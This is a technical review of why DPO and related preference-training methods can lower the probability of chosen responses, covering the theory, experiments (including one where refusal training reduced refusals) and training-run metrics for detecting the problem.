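- rejected response: ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ − ‖g_r‖²

The margin grows by ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative. But the chosen response loses probability whenever the inner product ⟨g_c, g_r⟩ exceeds ‖g_c‖², and the rejected response gains probability whenever the inner product exceeds ‖g_r‖². The paper calls this coupling "gradient entanglement". If g_c has length 3, g_r has length 5 and their inner product is 12, the chosen response changes by 9 − 12 = −3 and the rejected one by 12 − 25 = −13. If the lengths are swapped, the changes are +13 and +3, so both responses gain. In the toy case, the inner product is 0.15 and ‖g_c‖² is 0.05, so the chosen response again changes at a rate of −0.1.

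This condition is exact for small steps on one pair, and Razin and colleagues derive the same condition for a particular set of parameters. It doesn't explain why the gradients would align, and for that Yuan, Zeng and colleagues point to text that the two responses share. They analyse two responses that differ in only one word, and assume for simplicity that the model uses the same logits at matching positions after that word.

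Where both responses have the same token after the differing word, training on the chosen response pushes that token's probability up and training on the rejected response pushes it down. The downward push is stronger if, as assumed here, the model expects the token less after the rejected word. Suppose the token has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.7 in the rejected one, with only one alternative token in each case. Its log-probability in the chosen response then falls at a rate of 0.04. At the differing word itself, the chosen word's log-probability rises at a rate of 1 if the two words were equally probable. Twenty-five such shared tokens would cancel that gain, and any more would make the whole chosen response less probable.

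One test of the idea used GPT-2 small and tweets labelled as positive or negative. The chosen response gave the right label and the rejected one gave the wrong label. When the response was only the label, the chosen one gained probability. It lost probability when the label was followed by "sentiment", and lost more with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for the chosen and rejected responses also became more aligned as the ending grew longer. At the token level, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were strongly aligned.

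The single-label result is compatible with the single-token displacement that Razin and colleagues observed, because the theorem behind it assumes frozen hidden states. This is the only setting in which both groups agree that the chosen token's probability cannot fall. In a fully trained model, whether it falls depends on the tokens and the geometry. Shared wording does not fully explain the fall, since Razin and colleagues found that edit distance was a poor guide to displacement on ordinary preference data.

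The relative lengths of the gradients matter as much as their alignment. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues observed that the rejected response often has the longer gradient, which makes both responses more likely to lose probability. The usual practice of fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO may contribute to this, because it makes their tokens more predictable and so tends to shrink g_c. With only two possible tokens, for example, a token's gradient with respect to the logits has length √2(1 − p), where p is its probability, so a token at 90% has a fifth of the gradient of one at 50%.

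### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, first consider the rejected response alone. Lowering a token's log-probability by gradient descent reduces its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most probable of them gets the largest increase. They prove for a simple softmax model that the rejected token's probability falls and that of the most probable remaining token rises. The probabilities of most other tokens tend to fall, especially when the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens and the rejected one is improbable. They call this the "squeezing effect".

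The table applies it to four tokens with independent logits and compares it with a full DPO step, which also pushes the chosen token up. The last two columns show initial rates of change in log-probability.

| Token | Probability | Push on rejected token only | Full DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.70 | +0.18 | −0.14 |
| Chosen | 0.15 | −0.37 | +0.86 |
| Other | 0.14 | −0.38 | −0.14 |
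| Rejected | 0.01 | −1.51 | −1.14 |

On its own, the update that lowers the rejected token's probability also lowers the chosen token's and raises that of the model's most likely token. Adding the update that raises the chosen token reverses both effects. Razin and colleagues therefore object that squeezing cannot by itself explain displacement, because a complete DPO step never lowers the chosen token's probability in the simple model where Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect.

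In real responses, though, the two pushes mostly act at different positions. After the responses diverge, training pushes down the rejected response's tokens in contexts that the chosen response never reaches, so no upward push cancels the squeezing there. The squeezing can then spread to the chosen response through parameters shared between positions. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the interaction is more complicated than their proof covers.

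Their experiments show the predicted pattern. They trained Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with up to 1.8 billion on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of these pairs, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, along with paraphrases and other texts. None of these kinds of response became more probable during DPO. The chosen response fell more slowly than its paraphrases because DPO pushes it up directly. Those paraphrases fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected response.

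To find the missing probability, researchers summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, so the next-token distributions had become much sharper, as squeezing predicts. However, the most likely tokens need not form a coherent response, so the measure does not show what the model would write.

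If unlikely rejected responses cause the squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. In a more direct test, Ren and Sutherland included the rejected responses in the preceding supervised fine-tuning, and the other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why DPO often works better on responses the policy generated itself, since these tend to be probable under it. For models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses whose gradient stays large even though the loss on the pair is already small.

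*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon, and attributes it to prediction errors that grow quickly along directions where the loss curves sharply. Keeping the terms separate is clearer, because squeezing is the effect on a distribution of pushing down an unlikely response, while displacement is any fall in the chosen response's probability, whatever the cause. Displacement therefore includes the fall caused by the geometry of the toy case, where the rejected token was as probable as the token that gained.

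### Is the push on the rejected response stronger?

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) offer a simpler explanation in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They write the loss in terms of two ratios, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is the chosen response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂ is the same ratio for the rejected response. In absolute value, the loss's derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂/x₁ times its derivative with respect to x₂. Once the relative margin is positive (x₁ > x₂), this factor is below 1, so they conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones.

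The asymmetry depends on the choice of coordinates. For the pair at (−118, −114) in the first example, the relative margin is 6, so the derivative for the rejected response, with respect to x₂, is about 400 times as large as the derivative for the chosen response, with respect to x₁. With respect to the log-probabilities, the two derivatives have the same size, βw. Training adjusts the model's parameters, and changes both probabilities and log-probabilities only through them. The DPO gradient gives g_c and g_r equal weight, so any real difference in speed comes from the lengths and alignment of those gradients, which the ratio x₂/x₁ doesn't measure.

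Even if the argument were right, it could not explain displacement. The derivative of the loss with respect to x₁ is always negative, so gradient descent in these coordinates always raises the chosen response's probability, however slowly. Feng and colleagues remark that the two gradients may partly counteract each other when the responses are similar. This anticipates gradient entanglement, but they don't derive it or report any experiments.

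### Interference between pairs

The analysis so far covers a single pair, but training averages over thousands. Kim and colleagues give a condition for a response that may appear in several pairs. One DPO step raises its probability if its actual win rate against the responses paired with it exceeds the rate implied by the current implicit rewards, and lowers it if the actual rate is smaller. At the start of training, the implied rate is 50%. A response that wins one comparison and loses two has an actual rate of 33%, so it should lose probability even though it was chosen in one pair.

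It makes sense for a chosen response to lose probability when its implied win rate is higher than its win rate in the data, but this is rarely the case. In most datasets each response appears once, so every chosen response has a win rate of 100%. The implied rate is always below 100%, so by this condition no chosen response should ever lose probability. The proof reaches this result because it leaves out how updating one response affects another.

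In experiments by Kim and colleagues, one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one and hardly changed that of an unrelated one. It also noticeably raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one. After one step on a whole set of pairs, however, many chosen responses lost probability. Kim and colleagues attribute this to correlations in meaning between responses from different pairs.

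Razin and colleagues derive one form of this interference for single-token responses. Training on a pair from another prompt changes the log-probability of the current prompt's chosen token in proportion to the similarity of the two prompts' hidden states times a coefficient. If the two pairs share no tokens, the coefficient is the probability of the other pair's rejected token minus the probability of its chosen token, both given the current prompt.

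Suppose one pair prefers Yes over No and another, on a different prompt, prefers Sure over Never. If the policy gives Sure 20% and Never 5% on the first prompt, the second pair's coefficient for Yes is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. If the two prompts' hidden states have a positive inner product, training on the second pair then makes Sure more probable on the first prompt and Yes less probable, even though the labels don't contradict each other. In a test on prompts from one dataset, Razin and colleagues found that all the hidden states had positive inner products, so such spillovers are probably widespread. Each may be tiny, but in a large dataset a pair is affected by thousands of them for every update on the pair itself.

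### The same effect in group-based reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method common in training models to reason, uses a group of scored responses that the policy generates for each prompt, rather than preference pairs. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation and weights the gradient of that response's log-probability by the result, called the advantage. If two of eight responses are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58.

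The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if we ignore length normalisation, shifting all the group's log-probabilities by the same amount has no first-order effect on the objective, as in DPO. The negative gradients from incorrect responses can again lower the probability of correct ones.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that this happens frequently and names it "lazy likelihood displacement". The term covers correct responses whose log-probability falls and those whose log-probability rises by less than a small threshold. This is broader than the definition of displacement used for DPO, so a count of lazy cases overstates how often the log-probability of correct responses falls.

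*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call a search tool several times before answering. Its theorem, like the one for whole responses in DPO, involves inner products of hidden states weighted by prediction errors. Incorrect responses push down the probability of a correct action more strongly when the model assigns them low probability or when their hidden states resemble those of correct responses. The first condition matches the squeezing account, and the second matches the CHES score.

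GRPO has a safeguard that DPO on a fixed dataset lacks. Because the policy generates the responses itself, a small update raises the average score in expectation. With scores of 0 and 1, this means correct responses as a whole become more probable, although one correct response may lose probability as others gain it. The guarantee weakens with small groups, large steps or repeated updates on the same responses.

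## Where the lost probability goes and what harm it does

When a chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it, and the harm depends on what those responses are. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially less preferable, for instance because they mean the opposite. Suppose the chosen reply to a dangerous request is "I can't help with that". Moving its probability to "Sorry, I can't assist" does no harm, but moving it to a set of instructions makes the model more likely to comply with the request, which the training was meant to prevent.

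The distinction is hard to apply to ordinary preference data, because the responses that gain probability are usually not in the dataset. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) calls them out-of-distribution responses, but the term covers every text outside the pair, including many good answers. Much of the probability may go to responses that were already likely under the starting model, as *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds and the squeezing effect would suggest, so the quality of that model matters a great deal. To see where the probability went, Razin and colleagues used tasks in which almost any answer is easy to classify as good or bad.

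### One prompt and one-word answers

In their simplest experiments, Razin and colleagues used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt contained a statement about whether ends justify means and asked whether the model would say it. They first fine-tuned the models with supervision for one epoch on 1,000 such prompts with one-word answers. They then ran DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They repeated this with ten different prompts per setting and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step.

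The chosen token's probability dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96, averaged over the runs in each setting. These averages use the largest drop between any two training steps in each run, so a drop may be measured from a peak that DPO itself had produced. The fourth column below instead compares step 100 with the start of DPO, using the paper's lists of the three tokens that gained the most probability in each run.

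| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest drop in the chosen token | Chosen token's average gain by step 100 | Less preferable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.18 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | rarely among the top three | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.71 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.84 | yes, Yeah |
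| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | not among the top three | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.86 | Maybe, No, Never |

In four of the six settings, the chosen token ended up more probable on average than it was before DPO. Razin and colleagues' formal definition of displacement compares the end of training with the beginning, so these settings do not meet it at step 100. They are still evidence that the chosen token can lose much of its probability for part of training while the loss falls continuously.

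The shift to opposite meanings was also brief. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" gained an average of 0.40 in probability in the first five steps and was among the top three gainers in all eight runs. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer in the top three, and lowercase "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. A model stopped at step 5 would often have answered the opposite of what its trainers wanted, but by step 25 it answered correctly with a different token. For the other two models, opposite answers were among the top gainers in only a few runs at step 5 and in none by step 25.

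When the two responses had opposite meanings, as when Yes was preferred over No, the lost probability went to variants of Yes, which is harmless. The catastrophic cases came from pairs with similar meanings, as the embedding explanation in the previous section predicts.

Earlier work had attributed displacement to long responses, interference between many pairs or the preceding supervised fine-tuning. These runs used one pair and one token per response, so displacement can occur without long responses or interference between pairs. Razin and colleagues also repeated the experiment on base models without the fine-tuning stage, and the largest drops ranged from 0.10 to 0.99. Of these models, only Gemma-2B shifted towards the opposite answer. With IPO instead of DPO, the drops ranged from 0.01 to 0.87.

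### Training a model to refuse

A second experiment tested whether the same thing happens with full responses and a realistic goal. Razin and colleagues wanted to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They used 435 of the 450 unsafe prompts in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, putting 85% in the training set and the rest in a test set.

Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both were refusals or neither was, a reward model picked the better one. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. DPO then ran for one epoch at β = 0.1, which was only about 12 updates, since there were about 370 training pairs in batches of 32.

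DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on the test prompts. These runs trained only for refusal and used no helpfulness data, so the drops don't reflect the trade-off between refusals and helpfulness that is common in safety training. In one example, Llama had produced two refusals to a request for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after DPO.

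The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by an average of 48 for Llama and 59 for Gemma. A fall of 48 makes a response about 10²¹ times less probable, so Llama almost never gave its original refusals. A third of its answers were still refusals, which means some of the lost probability had gone to differently worded refusals and the rest to compliance.

Several checks support the explanation that similar pairs caused the damage. Refusal rates also dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, so the drop didn't depend on pairs of two harmful answers, where the training data rewarded the better one. Results were similar when they broke ties at random, so the drop probably didn't happen because the reward model preferred refusals that came closer to helping. IPO also lowered the refusal rates.

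Razin and colleagues also trained on pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer, written by various other models and labelled by people. The chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rates did not drop. The comparison with the original pairs is imperfect because the learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for these pairs and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the original ones. For each dataset, they chose from five rates the largest at which training remained stable. The higher rate was also 50 times the one they used for DPO on general preference data, and a less aggressive run would presumably have shifted less probability.

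Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO generally has this effect. Both models are from 2024 and small by current standards, and replications on newer models are hard to find.

### Near-identical responses

Pairs with similar responses are common outside safety training. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and found that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell on training and held-out pairs. They attribute this largely to similarity between the responses in a pair, and print two examples from UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen and rejected responses both read "Female." In the other, both state that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, but the chosen response adds that he is the protagonist.

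The first example is harmless because the gradients of two identical responses cancel exactly, so the pair has no effect on training. The second does affect the policy, but many other wordings convey the same fact, and shifting towards one of them would do no harm.

In mathematics, a single changed digit can make a solution wrong. Pal and colleagues, who proposed DPO-Positive in 2024, suggested that displacement is worst when the two responses differ by only a few edits. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists their paper among four that found DPO tends to degrade mathematics and reasoning. The 2026 paper's explanation is that such problems have few correct responses, so probability that leaves a correct one is likely to move to an incorrect one.

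### Evidence from reasoning tasks

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed figures in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH). The model wrote 20 or 30 solutions to each problem. They used solutions with the right final answer as chosen responses and those with a wrong one as rejected responses. One version of the training added a second loss that directly raises the log-probability of the chosen response.

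| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised, on chosen responses | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the added loss | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Chosen log-probability under DPO alone | falls | barely rises | barely rises |

On GSM8K, the added loss raised accuracy by 11 points over DPO alone and stopped the chosen responses from losing probability. Pang and colleagues suggest that keeping this probability from falling may help explain the higher accuracy. But the added loss also teaches the model to imitate correct solutions, which is useful in itself. Training the model to imitate them before DPO did not have the same benefit, reaching only 60.3% accuracy.

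Across the three tasks, displacement does not coincide with harm. On GSM8K, plain DPO improved accuracy by 6 points while the chosen responses lost probability. On MATH, the chosen responses did not lose probability, but DPO did not improve accuracy, and when applied after supervised training it cut accuracy from 16.8% to 10.5%. Something other than displacement must have limited DPO on MATH.

In another mathematics experiment, however, the model trained without the added loss performed better. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) trained models to solve problems over several turns, in repeated rounds of a DPO variant. In the third round, the chosen responses had an average log-probability of −126 with the added loss and −166 without it. But the model trained without it had a much wider margin over the rejected responses, 184 against 96, so the added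 loss may have hurt by weakening the contrast between correct and incorrect solutions.

### Why some fall is to be expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that chosen responses should lose probability under the usual training recipe. Their argument starts from an identity. If the reference policy generates the responses, then

average of log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

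Any change to the policy, good or bad, makes the divergence positive and therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference policy's own responses.

Suppose the reference policy gives 100 responses a probability of 1% each, and training raises the better 50 to 1.8% each and lowers the others to 0.2%. The policy has improved, but the average log-probability across all 100 has fallen by 0.51, because each better response gained 0.59 and each worse one lost 1.61.

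If the usual fine-tuning before DPO makes the reference policy's outputs resemble the chosen responses, the identity also applies to the chosen responses, and their average log-probability must fall. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. When the model was fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell. Without that fine-tuning, the implicit rewards showed little trend, and those of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

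The argument has a gap, because the identity covers all of the reference policy's responses, not just a favoured subset. In the example, if the chosen responses all came from the better half, their probability would rise. When the policy generates both responses of a pair, as in the refusal experiment, the chosen one is by design the better of two samples, and the identity does not require its probability to fall. A single epoch of fine-tuning also does not make human-written or model-written answers typical outputs of the reference policy.

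The identity also does not determine how large the fall is. The fall equals the KL divergence, which is small if the policy stays near the reference policy. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues themselves warn that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of extrapolated responses, which could cause overfitting.

### Does a higher chosen likelihood mean better answers?

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024; not the Shi and colleagues who compared DPO with RLHF) tested this directly in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings of each method's main coefficient. During training they recorded the average log-probability per token of held-out chosen responses. They also had the models answer 433 varied prompts and used a reward model to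 score the answers against those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other chat models.

Models scored best at intermediate likelihoods. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the relationship between chosen likelihood and win probability better than a straight line, with an error about a quarter smaller for both model sizes. Models that combined the highest likelihood for chosen responses with the lowest for rejected ones did not win most often, and under DPO and IPO, very large gaps between the two likelihoods were associated with worse answers after about 1,000 steps.

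Shi, Land and colleagues attribute the benefit of a slightly lower likelihood to diversity. Models that gave the chosen responses less probability produced more varied text, which seemed to help on unfamiliar prompts until the variety became excessive. However, the evidence is a set of correlations across training runs, and changing β or the number of steps affects much besides the chosen likelihood. The scores also depend on the preferences of a single reward model.

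On two trivia benchmarks with short factual answers, by contrast, models with a higher chosen likelihood answered more accurately, whether graded by word overlap or by GPT-4o. This fits the argument about mathematics. A factual question has few good answers, so probability that leaves one is less likely to reach another than it is with an open-ended request, which has many.

Displacement has done the least visible damage in general chat training. Razin and colleagues note that DPO and related methods have improved instruction following and benchmark results, and infer that displacement may often be benign in such settings.

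### Telling harmless cases from harmful ones

How far the chosen responses' probability falls is a poor guide to the harm done. When Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, the chosen responses still lost 46 units of log-probability for Gemma and 28 for Llama, yet refusal rates rose. In the original experiment, Gemma's chosen responses had lost 59 units and its refusal rate had dropped sharply. Much of the probability that the chosen responses lost in the filtered run must have gone to other refusals.

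The quality of both responses in a pair matters more. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that a preference label can apply to two good responses, two poor ones or one of each. If both are poor, the model should become less likely to produce either, so a falling chosen likelihood is a good sign. If both are good, the model should learn to imitate both, and lowering the likelihood of one risks lowering the other's too. Most pairs in the refusal experiment contained two acceptable refusals. The label does not distinguish these cases, so a developer needs ratings of the individual responses or has to inspect the pairs.

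The evidence also suggests that displacement is more dangerous when there are few acceptable answers or the starting model already tends strongly towards bad ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with about a quarter of the unsafe prompts before DPO, so any probability that left its refusals was likely to move to compliance. Both conditions are plausible inferences, because no experiment described here varied either one while holding the rest fixed. There is somewhat stronger evidence that displacement is more harmful when the two responses in a pair are similar. With the same models and learning rate, refusal rates fell when Razin and colleagues trained on all the pairs and rose when they kept only the least similar ones. But the filtering also removed about 95% of the prompts and shortened the training, so the difference may not be due to similarity alone.

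## Detecting both failures in a training run

Measuring either failure takes little compute because both depend on only four log-probabilities per pair. The loss curve doesn't show either failure, but other metrics do, and some of them are available before training starts.

### Reference margins

One forward pass of the preference data through the reference policy gives δ_ref for every pair. DPO uses these values anyway, and Yang and colleagues save them before training starts. The prompt format and any truncation must match the training run. For example, cutting a 700-token response to 512 tokens removes more than a quarter of the terms in its log-probability.

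Pairs with negative margins at the start of training are the ones the model ranks wrongly, and their share is a fair forecast of the share it will rank wrongly at the end. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia-2.8B experiment, the model ranked fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs correctly by the best checkpoint. At that rate, a dataset with 50% misordered pairs would gain at most 5 points of ranking accuracy, and less if some correctly ranked pairs became misordered.

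The reference margin also determines the loss each pair must reach before the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. By the threshold theorem, this loss is −log σ(−βδ_ref). Chen and colleagues recommend using the formula to find hard pairs without training anything. At β = 0.1, a pair with a reference margin of −30 must reach a loss of 0.049, so such pairs are worth reading before the run. Some may be mislabelled, and others may have a chosen response that is much longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues noticed that easy pairs tend to have less ambiguous labels than hard ones, but the margin alone cannot show why a particular pair is hard. It also does not predict whether the chosen response will lose probability.

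### The CHES score

The same forward pass can supply the CHES score, which estimates how much training on a pair will lower the probability of its chosen response. The developer sums the hidden states from which the model predicts each response's tokens, from the last token of the prompt to the second-to-last token of the response. The score depends only on these sums, so the developer stores just two vectors per pair, one for each response.

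The score treats every coefficient in the underlying theory as positive, but Razin and colleagues found that only about 69% are. They therefore tested whether the score predicts displacement in real training. They scored a random 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and selected 512 pairs around each of five percentiles of the score: the lowest, 25th, 50th, 75th and highest. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each group for one epoch, or 16 updates, and measured the change in the average log-probability of that group's chosen responses.

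As predicted, for every model tested, the higher a group's CHES percentile, the more probability its chosen responses lost or the less they gained. They lost a great deal of probability in the highest group and gained some in the lowest. These results are averages over three runs. Razin and colleagues found similar results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human preferences, and with IPO in place of DPO.

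Two other similarity measures failed the same test: edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had linked to displacement, and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden states. When Razin and colleagues grouped pairs by either measure, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every group, and the few declines were small. Presumably each group contained a mix of pairs with high and low CHES scores.

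The score's dependence on length, described earlier, may account for part of this success. The rejected response is often the longer one in pairs with high scores, while the chosen response is often longer in pairs with low scores. Razin and colleagues did not compare against a score based on length alone, so it is unclear how much the hidden states add. The test also compares averages over 512 pairs, which gives little evidence of how well the score predicts the outcome for a single pair.

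The length-normalised score avoids this bias, but the evidence for it comes from the refusal experiment. There it tended to rank pairs of two refusals, or of two harmful answers, above pairs with one of each. Keeping the 15% of pairs with the lowest scores worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. These cutoffs suit a dataset in which most pairs contained two refusals, and one could probably keep a much larger share of a more varied dataset. The score has no known value at which displacement begins, and it does not indicate which responses will gain the lost probability.

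A small gap between a judge's ratings of the two responses is a warning sign that is easier to check. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the Pang group that ran the reasoning experiments) report that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one point. They split the dataset into three parts by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The smaller the gap, the slower the loss fell and the lower the win rate.

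Pang and colleagues suggest displacement as a reason to avoid DPO on such pairs. But their training curves for the three groups show only the loss, reward accuracy and reward margin, none of which can reveal displacement. A rating gap also measures differences in quality, not wording, so two solutions to a mathematics problem can have very different ratings and still differ by a single digit.

### Five pairs partway through training

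During training, the developer can compare δ_θ with δ_ref for each pair. Suppose five pairs have these values partway through a run with β = 0.1.

| Pair | δ_ref | δ_θ | Loss needed for the correct order | Current loss | Relative margin positive? | Ranked correctly? | In U? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −5 | 0.127 | 0.201 | yes | no | yes |
| B | −3 | 2 | 0.554 | 0.474 | yes | yes | no |
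| C | 4 | 9 | 0.913 | 0.474 | yes | yes | no |
| D | −8 | −2 | 0.371 | 0.437 | yes | no | yes |
| E | 12 | 11 | 1.463 | 0.744 | no | yes | no |

Ranking accuracy is only 60%, and 40% of the pairs are in U, even though the mean loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.466 and reward accuracy is 80%. The run would appear to be going well from the loss and reward accuracy alone.

The losses of individual pairs are no better a guide. Pair A has the lowest loss, although its rejected response is still about 150 times as probable as its chosen one, while pair E has the highest loss, although its chosen response is about 60,000 times as probable as its rejected one. A developer who checked pairs in order of loss, highest first, would start with E and reach A last. Comparing averages doesn't help either, because A and D have not reached their thresholds even though the mean loss is well below the five thresholds'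 average of 0.686.

Reward accuracy counts E as a failure because its margin fell from 12 to 11, and A and D as successes because their margins rose. It also ignores the size of a change, so it would be 100% even if every margin had risen by only 0.01.

Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of δ_θ, so it can be calculated without the reference policy. In this batch it rose from 40% to 60% because B flipped to the correct order. The same rise could have come from two pairs flipping to the correct order and one flipping to the wrong order. The four groups that Chen and colleagues used separate such cases. The pairs that both the reference policy and the current policy rank wrongly can usefully be divided again, into pairs in U and pairs whose margin is no better than at the start. The margins of the pairs in U are at least improving, while the other pairs may have bad labels, or updates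 from other pairs may be outweighing theirs.

Pairs can leave U in either direction, so the share in U is best read together with the share of pessimistic pairs that have flipped. To tell whether a pair in U is still moving, the developer has to compare its margin at two checkpoints.

The average absolute margin on pessimistic pairs, which Yuan and colleagues tracked, also shows movement. In the example, the average for the pessimistic pairs (A, B and D) has risen from −10.3 to −1.7. Ranking accuracy misses some of this progress because A and D have moved a long way without flipping. But large margins can dominate the average. If A had jumped to +20, the average would be +6.7 even though D was still in the wrong order. A median would be less sensitive to such jumps.

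### Whether the chosen responses lost probability

None of these measures would detect displacement, because they all depend on differences between the two responses. The developer also needs separate figures for the chosen and rejected responses, such as their average implicit rewards. If the reference policy is the starting checkpoint and the loss has fallen, a negative average implicit reward for the chosen training responses means displacement has occurred.

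Implicit rewards are also less noisy than raw log-probabilities. Each batch contains different responses, and long ones have much lower log-probabilities than short ones. If the log-probabilities of chosen responses have a standard deviation of 100, the average over a batch of 32 has a standard deviation of about 18, which would hide a fall of 4. The implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the same response, so most of this variation cancels out.

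An average can hide severe cases. If nine chosen responses gain 5 units each and a tenth loses 40, the average change is +0.5, although the tenth response has become more than 10¹⁷ times less probable. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* therefore plots the change for each of the 92,900 chosen responses in a dataset of Reddit summaries. After one epoch of DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a significant portion had been severely displaced. Instead of inspecting a full histogram, a developer could record the 5th percentile of the change and the share of chosen responses that lost probability.

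Two further measurements hint at the kind of displacement. The first is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. If chosen responses lose probability while entropy falls, the model is concentrating probability on other tokens, consistent with the squeezing effect, whereas rising entropy means the probability is spreading out. The second is the share of positions at which the chosen response's token is also the model's top prediction. This share can stay steady while the response's log-probability falls sharply, because a few tokens may cause the whole fall. For example, a single token that drops from a probability of 10% to one in a billion lowers the response's log-probability by about 18.

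### What training libraries log

Hugging Face's open-source library TRL includes a trainer for DPO. The metrics below come from the trainer's documentation page, *DPO Trainer*, for the development version after release 1.10.0.

| Measurement | In TRL's default log? |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses | yes, as averages |
| Implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses | yes, as averages |
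| Reward accuracy | yes |
| Relative margin | yes, as an average multiplied by β |
| Entropy and the share of tokens predicted correctly | yes |
| Reference margins | no |
| Ranking accuracy | no |
| Share of pairs in U | no |
| Absolute margin on pessimistic pairs | no |
| CHES score | no |

A developer can therefore use the default log to detect displacement, but not to count the pairs that remain in the wrong order. The documentation mentions that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely, not by making chosen ones more likely. It does not mention that reward accuracy can be high while many rejected responses remain more likely than the chosen ones.

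Ranking accuracy and the share in U can't be calculated from the logged averages, because both require the margins of individual pairs. If the logged log-probabilities are totals per response, subtracting the average for rejected responses from the average for chosen ones gives only the average absolute margin. For the five pairs, this average rises from −3 to +3, but two pairs are still misranked.

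TRL accepts a custom function for extra evaluation metrics and can compute the reference log-probabilities in advance, but neither option works with its faster Liger kernels. A separate script may be simpler. It can score a fixed set of pairs under both models and save the four log-probabilities for each pair, from which every margin can be computed.

Other libraries log different metrics. Twinkle's *DPOMetric* also tracks the average reference log-probabilities of both responses, which gives the average reference margin but not the number of pessimistic pairs. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* for its training service, Tinker, lists the loss, reward accuracy, margin and average implicit rewards as key metrics.

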